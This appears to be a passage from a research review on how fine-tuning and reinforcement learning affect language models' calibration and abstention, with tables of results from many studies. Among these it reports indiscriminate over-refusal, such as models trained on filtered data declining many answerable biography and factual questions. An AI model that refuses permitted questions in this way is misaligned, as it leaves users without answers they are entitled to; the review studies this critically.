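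If the model uses the first coordinate to decide whether to abstain, it will now answer everything. The separation has collapsed in the coordinate the model uses, as Shen and colleagues argue, but the information still exists elsewhere, as Shi and colleagues argue.

Results from probes transferred from the starting model are harder to reconcile with a collapse, because these probes measure the signal in its original place. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a transferred probe scores known questions 3 and unknown ones −3, and a positive score means "answerable". If fine-tuning adds 5 to every score, they become 8 and 2. The AUROC is still perfect because the order is unchanged, but every question now counts as answerable. This resembles the outdated thresholds that Shihab and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

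A uniform shift would not explain why the groups overlapped in Shen and colleagues' plots. The two teams may disagree because fine-tuning damaged their models to different degrees. Shen and colleagues trained until abstention disappeared, while Shi and colleagues' models still refused unanswerable questions 31 to 35 percentage points more often than answerable ones. Models might still know their limits after moderate fine-tuning but lose that knowledge under prolonged memorisation. The two teams also used different questions and slightly different versions of Llama.

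### An experiment that would decide between them

No published study appears to have run both tests on the same fine-tuned model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a method that could settle the question, but on a different task. It asked six models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, both before and after general post-training, the stage that turns models into assistants. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' answers did not reflect this, and post-training made the answers worse on average.

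Laubrock then copied activations from one version of a model into another to find where the change occurred. From the middle layers onwards, the change was in the activations at the question after the text, not in those at the text itself. This suggests that post-training mainly altered how the models used the information.

To apply this to abstention, researchers could fine-tune one model on Shen and colleagues' contracts and save copies at several stages, from light training to full memorisation. They would train a control model for equally long on facts it already knew. They would then test the models on pairs of questions with the same wording, such as one asking where a famous author was born and one asking the same about an obscure author the starting model did not know, so that wording alone would not show which question the model should decline.

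At each stage, the researchers would copy the fine-tuned model's activations for the author's name into the starting model. If the starting model still abstains on the obscure author, the activations must still mark the name as unfamiliar, and only the fine-tuned model's use of that information has changed. If the starting model begins to invent birthplaces, the fine-tuned model has probably lost the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. Copying activations can disrupt the starting model for unrelated reasons, so the researchers would also need to check that it still answers the questions about famous authors correctly.

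## Which training examples make a model overconfident?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't already learned tends to increase its errors, while fine-tuning it on questions it can already answer tends to make it overconfident. The second finding is the most direct experimental argument that breadth worsens calibration, because a broader model can already answer more of the questions in any training set. But the experiments varied the training examples, not the breadth of the starting model.

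### Sorting facts by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted short factual questions, such as where a person was born, by how well Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

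| Category | How the model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some sampled answers right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions that differed in their share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other people, places and things, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

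The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy then fell from 43.0% to 38.8% by the fiftieth pass. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to results from all the training sets:

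$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here accuracy is in percent, and k and u are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the training examples are unknown, learning all of them therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, such as who founded a company, but by less than half as much per example.

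Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Also removing the unknown examples made almost no further difference, because the model had barely begun to learn them. Another remedy was to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". The table shows results per 100 test questions for the half-unknown set, calculated from the published rates.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Training length | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
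|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, relabelling cost about 7 right answers and removed about 35 wrong ones.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training a model on facts it doesn't already know teaches it to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence for a different cause, interference between similar names. When they raised the number of invented places from 10,000 to a million, the loss of accuracy on real places grew to 39 points with city-like names but stayed at or below 4 points with random identifiers. If the model had only learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm.

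### Familiar questions and rising confidence

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same categories to study calibration. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six equal-sized sets of school science questions, ranging from all unknown to all highly known. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and it was already worse with one known question in five than with none. The pattern also appeared with two other question sets, three other models, and medical exam questions that the model answered in its own words.

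Models become overconfident because fine-tuning keeps increasing their confidence after they have learned to choose correctly. The loss is the negative log-probability of the right option, so raising that probability from 60% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.01.

When Llama3-8B was trained on questions it already knew, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After training on known questions, its average confidence on unfamiliar material was above 85% for both right and wrong answers, and its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions.

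In the multiple-choice experiments, a question counts as "unknown" if the model never answered it correctly in 160 samples. A model guessing at random among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once, so these are questions on which the model consistently preferred a wrong option. Training on them corrects confident mistakes, which could improve calibration for reasons other than the novelty of the facts. This objection applies less to the medical questions without options.

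The same account also fits a quite different task. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict users' next "likes", which no model could know in advance, in a case study from Luxembourg. The 8-billion-parameter version reached an ECE of 0.0056.

### More errors but better calibration

Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Wang and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training on unfamiliar facts can increase wrong answers while narrowing that gap. For example, suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on familiar questions and another for a long time on unfamiliar facts, then asks both the same 100 questions.

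| Fine-tuned on | Right | Wrong | Confidence in every answer | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 60 | 40 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Unfamiliar facts | 50 | 50 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The second copy gives ten more false answers but is much better calibrated, which helps only if its users or the system act on low confidence.

The studies still disagree about accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that removing known examples improved it, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples at best left it unchanged. One possible reason is that a science question can teach reasoning that helps with other questions. A person's birthplace is an arbitrary fact, like those behind the singleton bound, and learning it doesn't help a model predict anyone else's.

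Training on "maybe known" facts may be a compromise between training on highly known facts and training on unknown ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, it gave an accuracy of 43.6% with early stopping, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts and 37.5% for unknown ones. Wang and colleagues compared only highly known and unknown examples, so the effect of "maybe known" facts on calibration remains untested.

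### Does encyclopedic knowledge cause overconfidence?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's encyclopedic knowledge itself undermines calibration during fine-tuning. A model with broad knowledge has already learned much of what is in almost any training set, and training on those familiar examples raises its confidence without making it more accurate.

This argument depends on how many of the fine-tuning examples the model already gets right, not on how many subjects the model covers. A model trained from scratch on medicine might get more medical examples right than a general model does, and fine-tuning on them could then make it more overconfident than the general model.

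The paper's own results also complicate its conclusion. The table shows four general models after ordinary fine-tuning on the school science questions. The last column gives each model's average confidence, calculated as its accuracy plus its ECE, assuming the model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 0.259 | 94% |
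| Llama2-13B | 73.6% | 0.209 | 95% |
| Llama3-8B | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6% | 0.085 | 99% |

The models with more knowledge of the material were slightly more confident, as the argument implies, but they were also better calibrated because they made far fewer errors. These models differ in many other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of knowledge. It does show that a model can have more knowledge of the material without being worse calibrated overall.

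### Treating familiar examples differently

Deleting familiar examples is not a reliable remedy. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known examples, calibration improved on one set of science questions and got worse on another. Their method, CogCalib, keeps every example but discourages high confidence on the familiar ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{calibration}}$$

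The first term is the usual training loss, and α sets the strength of the second. I is 1 for a familiar example and 0 for an unfamiliar one. CogCalib counts an example as familiar if its loss on the first term is below a threshold, which it updates during training because the model keeps learning. It starts sorting examples only after a short period of ordinary training, so the model gets used to the answer format first.

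Wang and colleagues tried three calibration terms, including label smoothing, which sets a target of roughly 90% for the right answer instead of 100%. They applied the calibration term selectively because using it on unfamiliar examples lowered accuracy on other tasks.

CogCalib cut Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy stayed similar. The next table shows Llama3-8B's ECE after fine-tuning on the school science questions, with the range for the three versions of CogCalib. Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature scaling on the same questions.

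| Tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (same set) | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025–0.073 |
| Business | 0.184 | 0.161 | 0.038–0.098 |
| Culture | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.035–0.103 |
| History | 0.192 | 0.174 | 0.063–0.121 |
| Psychology | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.095–0.148 |

The benefit also extended from medicine to law. After ordinary fine-tuning on the medical questions, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.226 on law. CogCalib lowered this to between 0.141 and 0.170, while temperature scaling fitted on medicine raised it to 0.342. A developer can therefore reduce calibration error outside the training field without questions from every other field, although the remaining error is substantial.

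These comparisons use an ordinarily fine-tuned model as the baseline, so they don't show whether CogCalib leaves a model better or worse calibrated than it was before any fine-tuning. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more confident, but no more accurate, in languages with little training data, even when the tuning data did not include those languages. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence.

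### Removing claims the model cannot recall

Developers can also remove facts the model doesn't know from the training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this with general instruction data, in which one answer may contain many claims. A second model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the starting model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. The second model then deleted the other claims, about a fifth of the total, or wrote a refusal if too little of the answer was left.

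Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36% of the claims from the model trained on the original data, and that model refused 4 requests. Wikipedia supported 56% of the claims from the model trained on the rewritten data, but that model refused 252 requests. The published figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell from about 5,100 to 2,600.

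A more controlled test varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers. Each training set contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model became much more cautious only when it already knew every factual claim in its training answers, although each training set contained the same number of refusals. When it knew half the claims, it was hardly more cautious than when it knew none. Perhaps knowing every claim let it learn to refuse when it lacked knowledge, because no training answer rewarded it for going beyond what it knew.

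Much of the added caution was indiscriminate. On three tests with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the rewritten data raised average refusals from about 50% to 70% on unanswerable questions and from 16% to 32% on answerable ones, so the gap between the two rates grew by only about 3 points. Becker and colleagues did not measure confidence, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that training only on known claims could make the model overconfident in the answers it still gives.

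Developers who specialise a model often want to teach it new facts, so deleting those facts may defeat the purpose. But fine-tuning may not teach the facts well. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, trained a Llama-2-7B chat model on a software library's documentation. It answered about 82% of test questions correctly, but most of those questions closely resembled the training examples.

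They then tested the model on 39 function and parameter names from the library. It could describe 20 of the 23 with self-explanatory names, such as `cancel_job`, but only 3 of the 16 with less obvious names, such as `test_cache`. Of the 23 it could describe in total, it correctly named 9 when asked which function would do a given task. When the researchers listed each of those 9 among similar invented names, it chose correctly only once. The model seems to have guessed from the names more than it learned the functions.

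This was a small study of an old model. Porwal and colleagues did not give the starting model the same tests, so the study doesn't show that fine-tuning increased guessing. But it shows why a high score on questions like the training examples is poor evidence that a specialised model knows its field.

### Overconfidence from preference training

General chat models are often overconfident before anyone specialises them, partly because of preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference training tends to make the model favour it well over 70% of the time. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

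General post-training worsens calibration more in some models than in others. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that it raised ECE from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B but only from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the overconfidence depended on who appeared to have given the answer. On average, the paper's six models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

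Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions from particular fields could correct much of the miscalibration. They trained four chat models on 3,000 questions drawn from MMLU, from a medical exam and from school science. One method taught the models only the right answers. The other also taught them to predict the text of the questions, and it penalized miscalibration.

| Model | ECE: before | ECE: first method | ECE: second method | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: first method | Accuracy: second method |
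|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

The first method also improved calibration on a separate set of science questions, where ECE fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. The second method made the models much more accurate on the original kinds of question but left them less well calibrated than the first method did. On the separate set, the two methods were about equally accurate.

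Xiao and colleagues attribute the repair to knowledge of the fields. But the first method raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, so the models may mainly have learned how confident to be on multiple-choice questions. The training set also covered many subjects, so the experiment does not test narrow specialisation.

The first method repairs overconfidence through ordinary fine-tuning on right answers, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that such fine-tuning makes models overconfident. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues' models initially got 37% to 57% of the test questions wrong, so the training set probably contained many unfamiliar examples. Xiao and colleagues also used one-twelfth of the learning rate that Wang and colleagues used with a similar training method, which may have kept the models from becoming overconfident again.

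Training length can also matter. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models over ten passes through their training data. A score for how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. A developer who uses accuracy alone to decide when to stop training could therefore select a version whose confidence is much less useful than the previous version's.

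## What does reinforcement learning on maths and code do to uncertainty?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers tends to make a model less willing to abstain, even on questions unrelated to the training. It usually lowers calibration error on the kinds of problems used in training, because the model gets more of them right, but studies disagree about whether it raises or lowers calibration error on other subjects.

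### A reward that makes guessing free

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an abstention gets the same reward as an error. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in how tests are graded, but here it directly shapes the model's parameters.

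Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group of answers to the same question:

$$A = \frac{r - m}{\sigma}$$

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times, abstaining four times, answering wrongly three times and answering correctly once. The correct answer has an advantage (A) of 2.65 and each of the other seven responses has an A of −0.38, so training discourages abstentions as much as errors. If none of the eight responses is correct, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore never reinforces abstaining, even on problems the model cannot solve.

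### Abstention after reasoning training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. After training, the models refused between 0% and 16% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test.

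They then repeated the training after making 10% of the problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number. Only a refusal earned the reward on these problems. The table compares the two kinds of training on unanswerable factual questions and on ordinary maths problems.

| Model | Refused unanswerable facts: ordinary training | Refused: with 10% unanswerable | Maths accuracy: ordinary training | Maths accuracy: with 10% unanswerable |
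|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 70% | 70% |

Both kinds of training used only maths, so a narrow subject alone does not explain why the models abstained less. The difference was that only one kind included questions that rewarded abstaining. The remedy lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points on one set of competition problems. Song and colleagues also did not test the models on answerable factual questions, so some of the refusals may be indiscriminate.

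Developers can also change the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods, TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation, that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. As with the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, a larger λ means the model must be more likely to be right before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

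The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Any response that avoids a definite answer counts as an abstention, including one that expresses uncertainty. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A language model classified the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time.

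Kirichenko and colleagues tested which stages of training affect abstention using Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Imitating example answers and then learning from preferences mostly increased abstention. The main exception was questions with missing details, on which abstention fell sharply during the imitation stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on maths and on instructions that a program can check, reduced abstention.

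The study's best-known figure, an average fall of 24% in abstention, comes from comparing two reasoning models with the general models they were built from. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions. However, developers trained both reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1) to imitate other models' written reasoning, rather than using reinforcement learning. The 24% therefore measures the effect of reasoning training more generally, and the Tülu comparison is better evidence about the effect of the reward.

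Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but did not make it abstain more, and on one set of maths problems it abstained less. Its reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer, which again suggests that the model had some uncertainty but failed to express it. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at about the same rate.

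### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on stated confidence too. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

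To see why honest confidence is best, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability gives the highest reward. That reward is p², so choosing an answer that is less likely to be right lowers it.

Not every scoring rule has this second property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the model could gain by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence would earn 0.

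Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of general factual questions, and separately on maths. For HotpotQA, they supplied passages and sometimes removed the ones that contained the answer. "Other tests" in the table are averages over five or six question sets that the training did not cover.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy: same field | ECE: same field | Accuracy: other tests | ECE: other tests |
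|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Rewarding only right answers lowered ECE on HotpotQA, which the model was trained on, and raised it on the other tests. After this training, accuracy and ECE added up to about 1 on both HotpotQA and the other tests, as they would if the model gave nearly every answer 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence no longer helped to identify errors. Accuracy rose towards that fixed confidence on HotpotQA but hardly changed on the other tests, which would explain why ECE fell only on HotpotQA.

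RLCR improved calibration both inside and outside the trained field. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to think about its uncertainty. On tests outside that field, such a prompt lowered the ECE of a model rewarded only for correct answers from 0.46 to 0.39, while the RLCR model scored 0.26 without the prompt. However, RLCR does not teach a model to abstain, so someone still has to decide what to do with guesses the model gives with low confidence.

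Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found similar effects after training three models on maths. On tests of other subjects, rewarding only right answers raised ECE from 0.34 to 0.48 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.44 to 0.53 in a Llama model, but only from 0.49 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B. With RLCR, ECE was 0.22, 0.28 and 0.20 respectively. However, the Llama model's maths accuracy was 52.1% with RLCR, compared with 59.5% when only right answers were rewarded. In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning, and is penalised for high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and lowered the Llama model's ECE on other subjects to 0.19.

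### Can one reward train both accuracy and calibration?

Even a reward that favours honest confidence can produce overconfidence if the training method distorts that reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced one such distortion to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Suppose a model predicts an event that happens 80% of the time, and its group contains two predictions, 80% and 95%. Under the logarithmic score, the 95% prediction scores 0.17 higher than the 80% prediction when the event happens and 1.39 lower when it does not, so the 80% prediction does better on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. Training then favours the 95% prediction, because it scores higher four times out of five. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, their model's predictions were calibrated.

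Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that there is a deeper conflict. They compare the direction in which training must move the parameters to raise accuracy with the direction that improves calibration:

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

In this formula, c is the model's average confidence, ℓ is the calibration loss, R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence of each response. The derivative is positive for an overconfident model, because lowering its average confidence reduces the loss. The covariance is positive if the model's right responses tend to be more confident than its wrong ones. The product is then negative, so the two directions conflict.

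For example, suppose half of a model's responses are right and have 95% confidence, and the other half are wrong and have 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 90%, but its accuracy is 50%. Producing more of the wrong responses would lower its average confidence, which the calibration term rewards.

The proof treats accuracy as fixed, though. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, average confidence would rise by one point, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 31. The formula therefore shows that raising accuracy conflicts with lowering average confidence, but not necessarily with narrowing the gap.

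Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids the conflict by rewarding the two parts of a response separately. The reward for correctness changes only how the model produces its reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it produces the confidence figure that follows. The target for that figure combines whether the response was correct with the average accuracy of its group, which varies less by chance than a single result.

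On five sets of competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 57.4% and an ECE of 0.372 after training with ordinary GRPO, 56.5% and 0.139 with RLCR, and 60.8% and 0.128 with DCPO. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. RLCR's largest loss of accuracy, from 40.0% to 32.8%, was on a set of only 30 problems.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods again over three training runs. RLCR was two to three points less accurate than ordinary GRPO on maths and code. DCPO avoided most or all of that loss but was less well calibrated than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.217 against 0.159 on maths and 0.153 against 0.075 on code. Separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy, but its earlier advantage in calibration did not reappear.

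Fan and colleagues also noticed that models trained to write their confidence as a number used only a few values, and often gave the same value to right and wrong answers. The researchers instead read confidence from the relative probabilities of two tokens reserved for the purpose. After training on code, their model had an ECE of 0.117 on maths, compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

### Why did "Thinking Out Loud" find better calibration?

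In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) came to a more favourable conclusion about ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested two models that had learned to reason by imitating another model, and versions of both that developers had then trained further by reinforcement learning, the smaller on code and the larger on maths. The table shows accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning.

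| Test | 14B, code: accuracy | 14B, code: ECE | 32B, maths: accuracy | 32B, maths: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 46.7% → 57.7% | 0.342 → 0.222 | 65.7% → 51.3% | 0.240 → 0.183 |
| Graduate-level science | 54.0% → 56.1% | 0.244 → 0.225 | 62.6% → 63.6% | 0.217 → 0.174 |
| Logic puzzles | 58.7% → 62.7% | 0.265 → 0.222 | 73.3% → 84.7% | 0.152 → 0.074 |
| Obscure facts | 5.7% → 5.3% | 0.719 → 0.705 | 7.3% → 6.8% | 0.702 → 0.624 |

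Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in every case. Higher accuracy explains some of this, but not the larger model's result on competition maths, where accuracy fell by 14 points. That model's average confidence there must have fallen further, from roughly 90% to 70%.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement with Damani and colleagues. Science and logic problems need the same careful reasoning as maths and code, so training on one can raise accuracy on the others. Fan and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO on code raised Qwen3-8B's maths accuracy from 43.9% to 56.4% and lowered its ECE on maths from 0.472 to 0.335. Lee and Lee, like Damani and colleagues, included more tests of factual knowledge, which practice at maths does little to improve. In Lee and Lee's tests of other subjects, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by four points and its average confidence rose by about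 ten.

The difference in starting models is a less convincing explanation. Zeng and colleagues' models could already reason at length before reinforcement learning, whereas Damani and colleagues' model had not been trained to do so. But Lee and Lee's Llama model had also learned to reason through imitation, and its calibration on other subjects still got worse.

Studies also reach different conclusions from similar results because they use different measures. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the ECE of token confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248 after ordinary GRPO. They still describe calibration as degraded, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy among the overconfident groups of answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Fan and colleagues used the same starting model and collection of maths problems, but AUROC rose from 0.644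 to 0.775. Differences in prompts or training settings may therefore matter as much as the reward.

Whether reinforcement learning appears to help or harm calibration also depends on which model it is compared with. On obscure facts, the 14-billion-parameter model's ECE was slightly lower after reinforcement learning (0.705) than before (0.719), but higher than that of a general assistant from the same family (0.625).

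Zeng and colleagues' results on abstention are much closer to those of AbstentionBench. Across two sets of factual questions, the 14-billion-parameter general assistant left 1,136 questions unanswered, while the imitation-trained model left 102 and the version with reinforcement learning left 103. At 32 billion parameters, the numbers were 2,492, 76 and 63. When the reinforcement-learning models answered questions that the assistants had declined, they were right only about 3% of the time, so most of the assistants' abstentions were sensible.

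Almost all of the difference was there before reinforcement learning began. The imitation-trained models started from the same pretrained models as the assistants, not from the assistants, so they may never have learned to say "I don't know", rather than learned it and then lost it.

### Results from commercial reasoning models

Commercial models do not become steadily less calibrated as they reason more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were best, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guesses given at 25% confidence.

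A quarter of the questions were about things a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave about 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, although their guesses were right more often than that. A model trained to reason can therefore still recognise a clearly unanswerable question. On short factual questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary assistants, perhaps because such questions need little reasoning.

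More reasoning can still lead to more guessing, as it did for Gemini 4 Carbon in Artificial Analysis's test. The GPT-5 and Gemini comparisons each varied only the amount of reasoning, so neither shows how training affected the models' confidence.

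## Does learning to express uncertainty in one field carry over to others?

When training in one field includes accurate confidence as a goal, the model's confidence usually becomes more accurate in other fields too, though by a smaller amount. Narrow training therefore does not have to make confidence less accurate elsewhere. Training a model to abstain also carries over, but the model may abstain more on every kind of question without getting better at choosing which to decline.

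### Early experiments

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question. The model stayed moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic it had not practised, but all the tests were arithmetic.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Training on more of the tasks improved the predictions, but those tasks were then no longer new to the model.

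### Three training fields and three new ones

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* covers a wider range of subjects. The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question ten times and counted how often its most common answer appeared. They set the target confidence to the percentage of answers with that level of agreement that were right. On university-level exam questions, for instance, if eight of the ten answers agreed, the chance of being right might be only 35%. Each training example used the model's own most common answer, right or wrong, so the training taught it no new facts.

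The model learned to rate its confidence in single answers, to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right, or both. The table shows how well it then rated its confidence in single answers in three fields outside the training data.

| Confidence training | ECE: TruthfulQA | ECE: medicine | ECE: law | AUROC: TruthfulQA | AUROC: medicine | AUROC: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
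| Rating one answer | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

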